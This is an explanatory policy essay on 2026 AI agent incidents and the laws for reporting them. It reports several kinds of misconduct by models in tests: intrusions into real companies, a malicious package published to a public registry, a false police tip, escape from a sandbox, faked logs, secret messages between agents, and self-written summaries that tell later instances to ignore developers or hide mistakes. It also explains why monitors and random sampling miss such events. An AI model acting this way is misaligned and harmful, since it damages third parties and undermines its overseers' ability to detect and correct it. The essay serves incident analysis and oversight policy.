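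All three intrusions happened during *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access. But it did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs it extracted passwords and other credentials, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data.
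- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

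Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found these three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. It usually would not have reviewed most of these runs. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six runs, but only a 10% chance of including the single run by Mythos 5. Each run also took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so even a reviewer with the right transcript might have had to read a great deal before reaching the attack.

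Anthropic reported on 9 September that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into real systems, in January. The July search missed this case because the AI agent used to find transcripts of tests that might have had internet access overlooked a set of them. Anthropic's staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR had agreed to investigate the intrusions but had not yet started reading the transcripts.

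### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed all of those, which would have taken people about 770,000 hours at five minutes per transcript. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

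An agent can have a good reason to open a web page, so the 1.9% is not a rate of misbehaviour. The four incidents involved seven runs, so about one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts belonged to an intrusion. That is a far lower proportion of true alarms than the gas detector's, and the search was workable only because software also did the second reading.

The July search missed the January case because the transcript was not among those chosen for review. A search can also fail when a filter discards a relevant transcript or a reader misjudges one. Since the January case reveals only an error in choosing transcripts, it can't be used to assess the readers' accuracy, and using it to calculate that the search caught 75% of incidents would be misleading.

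The wider search largely fixes that error, but the other two are harder to measure. It found all four known incidents, which is weak evidence because a search that missed half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. They were also an easy test, since Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. Planting made-up intrusions among the transcripts would give a better estimate, especially if the people who wrote them had no part in designing the filter.

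Anthropic tested its monitors on the three July incidents. Its new real-time monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour. The filters it ships with Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked all three attacks. But new monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to classify the behaviour as harming nobody.

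The monitor and the agent in effect made the same mistake for the same reason. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each tool call without the preceding reasoning. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. A second monitor that saw only actions and results might therefore catch cases that the first one misses, although Anthropic did not report testing such a monitor on all the transcripts.

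In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged tasks that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so the flawed tasks stayed in use longer. This resembles alarm fatigue in intensive care, though Anthropic does not say whether the number of flags caused the mistakes. It has since tightened the criteria for dismissing a flag.

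If developers penalise a model during training for suspicious reasoning in its chain of thought, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out, which makes the transcript less useful as evidence. Anthropic tries to keep the chain of thought out of training for this reason, but found that a fraction of its training runs had included it by accident.

### Running a near miss again

The research model stopped its attack, which Anthropic took in July as a cautiously hopeful sign that newer models behave better. When its researchers later reran the model from different points in the transcript, it continued attacking in most of the reruns. The good outcome was therefore probably luck, and Anthropic's first interpretation was similar to the reaction to near misses that Dillon and Tinsley found.

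AI transcripts have the unusual advantage that a developer can restart the same model from the same point hundreds of times and count the outcomes. The developer can also change one piece of evidence and see what difference it makes. A chemical plant cannot replay a stopped leak, and nuclear analysts have to rely on a model of the reactor. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 more clues that nobody had authorised an attack, the model went ahead with it significantly less often. With Mythos 5, clearer signs that the target was real made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous.

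The reruns also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July it had described the intrusions as closer to operational failures than failures of *alignment*, the effort to make models act as their developers intend, because the models had apparently believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued the task recklessly. The July post described the events correctly but probably misidentified their cause, which Anthropic blames on its wish to publish quickly. It would have lost little by publishing the facts in July and leaving the cause open.

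### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less severe behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

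In the best-documented case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone who matched the description. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but did not mention forms.

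The site's software marked Claude's false tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the event was a near miss. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, which independently confirmed Anthropic's account.

In another test, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice version of a government form. Mint reports that several times during the test, when the practice page failed to open or closed by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the real form. The agency might have taken each submission for an isolated mistake, since only someone with all the transcripts could see the pattern.

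Anthropic said in September that its wide search found nothing else as severe as the four intrusions. The October cases do not contradict this, but they show how much a search's results depend on what the searchers consider worth reporting.

### What OpenAI found, and what others found first

The Hugging Face breach began in tests that ran without active monitoring of the models' behaviour. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails, cheated on a test of hacking skill by escaping OpenAI's isolated environment and getting into a Hugging Face database that contained the answers. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI has acknowledged that an internal team saw its models communicating without authorisation as early as late May and that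 nobody escalated it.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. They published their report on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

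On 16 September OpenAI announced a voluntary system for disclosing its models' unauthorised actions in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company had often waited until it had several cases to publish together, or had included them in the documents that accompany new models. It will now publish some cases before it has fully dealt with the behaviour.

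Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate further. Technical staff decide whether to publish, according to ITPro. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says the framework has three tracks.

| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
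|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little more investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs some technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, and may involve notifying outsiders or a broader safety review | None |

OpenAI's targets are fast for cases it already understands, but the events in the last row, which are the most likely to have harmed someone, have no deadline. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach would have been on this track with no deadline. OpenAI could follow the nuclear rules by setting a short deadline for a first notice and allowing more time for the explanation.

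The framework also leaves every decision about publication to OpenAI's own staff, who have the technical knowledge but work for the company that a bad report would embarrass. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. Such criteria matter for incidents like the wiki posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the posts fit none of the European Union's reporting categories cleanly.

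Two of the first six reports concern summaries that agents write for themselves. During a long task, a model may summarise its work so far and continue from that summary. One unreleased model added unrelated instructions to 27 summaries, including one that told the next instance to ignore the developer's messages. Some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions to hide mistakes. In one example, an agent that could not find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. A reviewer who relied on such summaries to save time could miss the behaviour he was looking for.

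In another of the six cases, models in training used an internal software repository as a message board, reading notes from other runs to improve their own answers. This broke the rules and also undermines the assumption that each run is an independent test, so a thousand runs may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones would.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

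OpenAI reviews its monitors' alerts in stages and checks a random sample of unflagged traffic. It now treats an unauthorised upload to a public file-sharing site as a top-priority incident, after agents that could not open each other's local files shared a spreadsheet that way.

A random sample of unflagged records can reveal that a monitor is missing common behaviour. If 0.27% of those records contained a hidden mistake, a sample of 3,000 would include about eight. But random sampling is almost useless for very rare events. Anthropic's four intrusions occurred in seven of 481 million runs, or about one in 69 million. At that rate, a reviewer would need to sample about 200 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of including one such run. METR tested how OpenAI monitored its internal agents and reported in October that it had found gaps.

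### How long it took

The table shows the delays in cases where a model acted on someone else's system. The dates for the Philadelphia case come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The dates for the Australian case come from Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which describes how an OpenAI agent got into a portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

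| Case in 2026 | Event | Developer found it | Affected party told | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 intrusion (Anthropic) | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Three intrusions (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | By September | September | September |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

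Anthropic took 72 days to discover the Philadelphia tip, nine more to tell the police and another two to publish. The police called the delay unacceptable. A rule requiring notice within a day of discovery would have shortened it by only about a tenth. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, and only reviewing the transcripts earlier could have reduced that part.

OpenAI discovered the misuse of the exposed key after ten days but took another 114 days to publish the case. If the new target of 12 business days had applied from the date of discovery, the report would have appeared in about the second week of June. The Indian Express reports that, in a test in October 2025, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file. This seems to be the same case that Financial Express lists as discovered seven months later, on 25 May 2026.

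These delays are probably shorter than the true average, because the table includes only events that someone has found. The delay for an intrusion recorded in an unread transcript is still growing. Developers cannot rely on victims to notice intrusions either, as the police tip and the July intrusions showed. The White House said on 9 October that it was now requiring developers to notify affected parties, but a developer can do so only after finding the event.

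### Why the published cases do not give a rate

OpenAI warned that its reports describe individual instances and do not show how often its models misbehave. One reason is that staff choose which cases to publish. In late September, Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), citing Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, many of them not public. If there were 20,000 episodes, OpenAI's 19 reported cases would be about one in a thousand.

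The larger number includes both successful and failed attempts to get past safeguards, during ordinary use and in tests where people were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm. Some of the failed attempts might count as *control near-misses*, the term in US federal guidance for events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an AI agent breaking its operator's controls.

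Even with a complete count, the rate depends on the denominator. Anthropic's figures give one affected run in 23,500 for the July search and one in 69 million for the wide search, although the wide search found one more affected run. The rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000 because most of the added transcripts came from situations in which the model had no reason to attack anything. The airport analysts made the same mistake when they included airliners that had never encountered a helicopter.

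Developers have published some rates of unauthorised behaviour by their models. Mediafax reports OpenAI's figures for summaries written to hide mistakes or misconduct. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results of automated checks on the model's outputs. Anthropic's September assessment adds figures from a simulated copy of the test in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package.

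| Behaviour | Where the developer measured it | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summary tells the model to hide a mistake or misconduct | Monitored summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol training | 2.15% |
| Same | Monitored summaries, GPT-6 Astra training | 0.27% |
| Getting around a restriction | Outputs of Claude Mythos Preview | Below 0.01% |
| Clear dishonesty | Same | Below 0.0002% |
| Severely harmful action | Simulated test, Claude Mythos 5 | About 80% |
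| Same | Simulated test, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |

The figures range from almost never to most of the time because they measure behaviour in different situations. The rates for Mythos Preview cover all kinds of work, most of which probably offers no temptation to break a rule. In the simulated test, the model can succeed only by breaking the rules. The first kind of figure is relevant to deciding whether to let an agent draft emails. The 80% is a much better guide to how an agent would behave in a hacking exercise with a possibly open internet connection.

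A low percentage can still mean many events. If a model produced a million outputs a day and tried to get around a restriction in just under 0.01% of them, it would make nearly 100 attempts a day.

The eightfold fall between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is encouraging because OpenAI measured the same behaviour in similar records. The newer model may hide fewer mistakes, but it may also phrase its instructions in ways that the monitor does not detect. Checking unflagged summaries from both models would help to distinguish these explanations.

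Another problem with simulated tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognises one, so the test can understate or overstate the danger. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to detect obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models but were a poor guide to how often any one of them would misbehave.

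## Rules and proposals for reporting AI incidents and near misses

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily published most of the cases they disclosed in 2026. California and the European Union already had laws on reporting AI incidents, and New York had passed one, but these laws mostly apply after people have suffered injuries or very large losses. They usually don't cover an agent that breaks out of a test without harming anyone.

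### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or have started to. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

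- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to a death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of a single event in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes a death or injury.
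- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to elicit this behaviour do not count.

Only the last of these triggers can cover a near miss. If thieves copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to an injury or a catastrophe. Late amendments limited some of the triggers to actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

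The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies the four triggers but has a much shorter deadline. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has a similar framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

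The EU's AI Act (2024) has separate rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems must automatically log events throughout their lifetime, and the companies that sell them and the organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. The sellers must also report any *serious incident*, defined as an incident or malfunction that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

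An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including logging. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The article on incident reports is in a different chapter of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it is probably delayed too.

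In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. By default, these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. The code sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days. Under it, developers also report near-miss data connected with a serious incident, but only after the incident has happened.

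In October 2026, three US federal agencies published voluntary practices that also cover near misses. The main category in these practices is the *control incident*, in which an agent oversteps limits its operator has set.

| | California | New York | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable models | US federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | From January 2027 | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | In force | Voluntary |
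| Who reports | Frontier developers | Same, for models developed or used in the state | Companies that sell the system | Model developers | Organisations that train or test agents |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same | Serious incident | Serious incident | Control incident |
| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | Same | No | Only as background to an incident | Yes |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | No fixed deadline |
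| Receiver | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | National authority | EU AI Office | NIST and NSA |
| Publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | None required | None required | Where appropriate |
| Log retention | None | None | At least six months | Five years for incident records, under the code | Enough to reconstruct the agent's actions |
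| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover for logging failures; national penalties for unreported incidents | €15 million or 3% of turnover | None |

The two state laws require every frontier developer to report, but they set fines only for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law requires developers to keep transcripts. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that deleted its transcripts unread might never have anything to report. Even the EU's six-month retention period for logs may be too short. Anthropic's staff did not discover the January intrusion by Claude Opus 4.6 until August, and a company that deleted logs after six months could have lost the evidence by then.

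The states might still learn of near misses from developers' risk summaries. Large developers must send the states regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An honest assessment would probably mention an agent that had recently escaped from a test, although neither law requires this.

New York can also expand its rules without a new law. *Rulemaking authority* (New York State Legislature, 2026) lets the office that receives the reports add reporting requirements that improve safety and transparency. California's Department of Technology will review SB 53 every year, but only its definitions of frontier models and their developers. The legislature would have to make any change to the definition of an incident.

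### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a hacking test. On 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The office later said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

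The first three triggers clearly did not apply, because nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. It is less clear whether the fourth applied. The law's exclusion for tests covers only those designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test measured hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, however, reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of test.

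There is also some evidence of deception. Mission Local, citing the evaluation group METR, reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. METR's report came out in late August, after the official testified at the hearing, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents cooperating in an unauthorised cyberattack could reasonably qualify, but a company lawyer could argue that breaking into one database is far from a billion-dollar disaster. A developer that wants to avoid reporting can probably find a defensible reading of the law that allows it to.

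New York's law uses the same trigger, so it would leave the same doubt. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted without a user's request. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the breach.

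OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and this provision fits the case better than anything in SB 53. The notice does not prove that the law required one, since a company may report a doubtful case to be safe. GovAI also notes that the EU does not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

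After the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would fill a gap, because SB 53 sets a deadline for reporting incidents but does not require companies to look for them. However, the request as quoted is only for monitoring, and a company could monitor thoroughly without telling the state what it found.

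### The federal practices of October 2026

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents on 16 October 2026. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", so the document uses the term "SI control incidents". The National Law Review gives the definitions.

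A control incident is an event in which one or more agents take significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies, controls or measures can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task or ensure human oversight. A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but made one imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

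The Hugging Face breach easily fits the first definition. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but only inside the test. The definition doesn't require harm to outsiders, so it also covers much milder cases. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the example of the Anthropic model that submitted real government forms instead of practice ones. The forms were 20 incomplete visa applications, and the State Department processed none of them.

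The near-miss definition is harder to apply. Anthropic's hacking exercises had internet access by mistake, which created a foreseeable risk in every run, including runs where the model never left the exercise. Counting each run would record one mistake as thousands of near misses. A single report on the faulty setup, with the number of runs it affected, would be more useful.

Under the practices, an action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a web page contains hidden instructions to send out passwords and an agent obeys them, the action counts as instructed. The distinction is useful for research, because an agent that obeys a criminal needs different repairs from one that breaks rules unprompted. But it is a poor test of whether to send an urgent notice, because investigators may need weeks to find out why an agent acted, and the victim needs to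 change its passwords in either case. For example, Hugging Face first reported an attack through a malicious dataset, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

The practices also describe what evidence to keep after an incident:

- the model's weights and intermediate versions saved during training
- the environment in which the agent was working, with its network logs
- time-stamped logs of reasoning and tool calls that the agent cannot alter
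- actions that a control rejected

The rejected actions are especially useful because each is something an agent attempted and a safeguard stopped. The agencies recommend checking key facts with people and with models from a different family. This might have helped with the Mythos 5 intrusion, where Anthropic's monitors accepted the model's belief that it was in a simulation. Before restarting an agent, the developer should also check that the repaired controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

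Developers should then notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised and give those organisations' security staff timelines and transcripts. After making any reports the law requires, they should voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about incidents and near misses. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

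TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises the NIST document for addressing developers but neglecting the organisations their agents break into. Its author, an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 cases disclosed by four developers between July and October and says about half reached an outside party. None of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. He wants organisations to keep their own logs of accounts, access tokens and other credentials, because an agent does not write those records and its developer may not report a breach for months. OpenAI, for example, told Australia about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened.

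This advice is sound, although Mitiga has an obvious interest in it and the practices do at least tell developers to notify victims. The Philadelphia police used their own website's records to confirm Anthropic's account of the false tip, which they could not have done if the site had deleted everything it marked as spam.

According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its general incident-response guidance and examine how logging needs to change for AI. It may also add a part on malfunctions and unintended actions that cause harm even when the system is technically secure.

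### The White House and Congress

A week before the practices came out, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. According to Hoefer, the task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. The task force is interested in a wider range of events than the three agencies are, including *jailbreaks*, in which a user gets around a model's safeguards.

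A requirement to report "immediately" is weak unless the rule says when the reporting period starts. New York's law is clearer because its 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The White House demand also does not seem to be based on any general law. CNA reported that, as of 16 September 2026, no federal statute broadly required AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm.

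Other federal and state laws cover some of the consequences. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice to people whose personal data has leaked, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about safety. None of these laws would normally apply to an agent that escapes from a test without affecting anything of value.

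Congress was considering at least two relevant proposals in September. One bill would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, which would cover many near misses. A Senate proposal would instead require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, known as a *duty of care*, and let the commerce secretary ask for evidence that they had done so. This could make developers keep better records, but without a reporting rule the government would have to know what to ask for.

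A standard set by Congress or a federal agency could replace part of the state systems. Both state laws allow officials to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. A developer that chose to comply this way would break state law if it failed to meet the federal standard, so even voluntary guidance could become binding. The October practices probably would not qualify, since they leave the reporting of control incidents to the developer.

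### Proposals for a reporting system

Wei and Heim argue that designing a reporting system requires choices along seven dimensions, which they derived from earlier research. They used nine case studies from safety-critical industries to draw lessons for the United States. The table applies the dimensions to SB 53.

| Dimension | California's choice |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Alert the state to serious risks and inform later laws |
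| Who sends and receives reports | Developers must report and the public may; the Office of Emergency Services receives |
| Type of incident | Injuries linked to stolen weights or lost control, catastrophes, deception |
| How far the risk has materialised | Mostly actual harm |
| Enforcement | Mandatory for developers, with fines for large ones |
| Anonymity | Anonymised yearly summary |
| Action after a report | The office must review it and may pass it to other authorities |

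The fourth choice conflicts with the first. The legislature wanted early evidence about risks that may never have caused a disaster, but most of the reporting triggers it chose require a disaster to have happened. If the law works as written, the office could receive no reports for years and not learn whether the danger is growing.

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations. Most would fill gaps that the 2026 cases exposed.

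| Recommendation | Gap in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | A spam filter stopped Claude's false police tip, and no rule required a report |
| Include training, testing and internal use | Many of the disclosed cases came from tests |
| Require independent investigations of serious events | OpenAI limited what outside investigators could examine |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face stopped the attack before anyone linked it to OpenAI |
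| Specify which data developers must keep | The state laws do not require them to keep transcripts |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | A company's own report can become evidence against it |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's announcement |

The second recommendation would help partly by making SB 53 clearer. The law does not exclude internal use, and its reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. But a developer could read the exclusion for tests too broadly, as KQED did.

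Retention and tracing seem the most urgent to me, because the other reforms depend on them. Investigators cannot examine a transcript that the developer has deleted, and a victim who cannot identify the developer does not know whom to ask for it. Both measures have drawbacks. Transcripts may contain private information from users, and the National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the federal practices with their privacy duties before an incident happens.

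An older proposal, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. The case of the wiki that OpenAI's agents took over supports this idea, because outside researchers published it before the company did. California and New York already let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the office in each state is allowed, but not required, to review those reports.

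NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates formal incident reports to a government from the continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and officials. The nuclear power industry does both, reporting events to the NRC and exchanging information more candidly through INPO. An AI developer may want to warn others about a weakness in test environments long before it knows whether an event met the legal threshold for reporting.

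### What public databases can capture

Public databases already collect reports of AI incidents. The best known, the AI Incident Database, had more than 2,000 reports by 2024, and its definition of an incident includes events that nearly caused harm. But it relies heavily on news stories, so it can include a near miss only after someone has made it public. The Soviet false alarm of 1983, for example, took about a decade to become public.

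In 2026 these databases could have listed the Hugging Face breach as soon as the company announced it on 16 July, but without naming OpenAI. Researchers found the agents' posts on the German wiki without OpenAI's help. The databases could not have listed Anthropic's intrusions and false police tip until Anthropic published them. Blocked attempts, which would be the largest group of near misses, almost never produce anything for a journalist to find.

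Counts from news stories also measure changes in the danger poorly. After OpenAI's announcement in July, developers searched old transcripts and reporters paid more attention, so the number of known cases would have risen even if agents had been behaving better. One event can generate dozens of articles, so a database that counts articles instead of events will exaggerate the rise. The databases also do not record how many tasks agents completed without trouble, so they cannot be used to calculate how often incidents occur per task.

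Incident databases are more useful as collections of examples. A company planning to connect an agent to a government website can search them for earlier cases and test for the same failure. An outside database also makes it harder for a developer to quietly leave an embarrassing event out of its own account.

### What carries over from nuclear power and aviation

The NRC's list of reportable events would be fairly easy to imitate. Nuclear plants must report certain failures of safety equipment even if nobody is hurt, so their staff do not have to decide whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased". An equivalent list for AI might include:

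- an agent reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to be isolated
- an agent using a password or access key that nobody gave it
- an agent altering a log or disabling a monitor
- a single cause defeating two safeguards at once

The Hugging Face breach would have met at least the first two. A blocked attempt with the other safeguards intact could stay in the developer's log, just as a failed pump with a working backup stays in a plant's internal records.

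Reporting near misses would take less work than it may seem. Suppose developers found 20,000 reportable near misses a year and spent two hours on each, the time NHTSA allows for a crash report. That would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 full-time employees across the industry. Finding the few important reports among the 20,000 would be harder. Quarterly summaries of minor events, like those stock exchanges send to the SEC, would help.

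Nuclear power's two-stage reports should also work well for AI incidents, because a single early deadline for both the facts and the cause would encourage companies to guess.

The NRC's precursor analysis needs more adaptation because it relies on years of failure data for pumps and valves, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. Developers can instead estimate probabilities by rerunning the model. Suppose an agent reaches a real company's login page during a test and stops. The developer restarts it 200 times from that point, and it attacks in 60 of the runs. The estimated chance of an attack is then about 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 36%. If security staff estimate that one such attack in ten would succeed, the near miss had about a 3% chance of becoming a break-in. A regulator could require developers to report near misses above a chosen probability.

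The calculation is limited because the one-in-ten figure is a judgement and the model may behave differently if it detects that the rerun is a test. The result is also weak evidence about the next model. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop considered AI incidents hard to reproduce, because a system can respond differently under similar conditions. Hundreds of reruns give an estimate of how often each response occurs, but only if the developer has kept the exact model and environment, which a customer or victim usually doesn't have.

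Aviation's confidential reporting is a worse fit for AI. NASA receives thousands of reports a month from pilots and others who saw what happened, and it can remove their names without making the reports less useful. When an agent misbehaves, the main evidence is often a transcript that belongs to the developer. There are also so few frontier developers that a description of the model and the test might identify the company even without its name. California's anonymised summaries will have the same problem and may end up too vague to be useful.

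Unlike an aircraft, an AI system under investigation can also interfere with the records. OpenAI's agents faked some of their own logs, so investigators need at least one log that the agent cannot access. Publication also carries an unusual risk, because a detailed account of how an agent avoided a monitor could end up in the training data of later models. Developers could share such details through a restricted channel and publish the rest.

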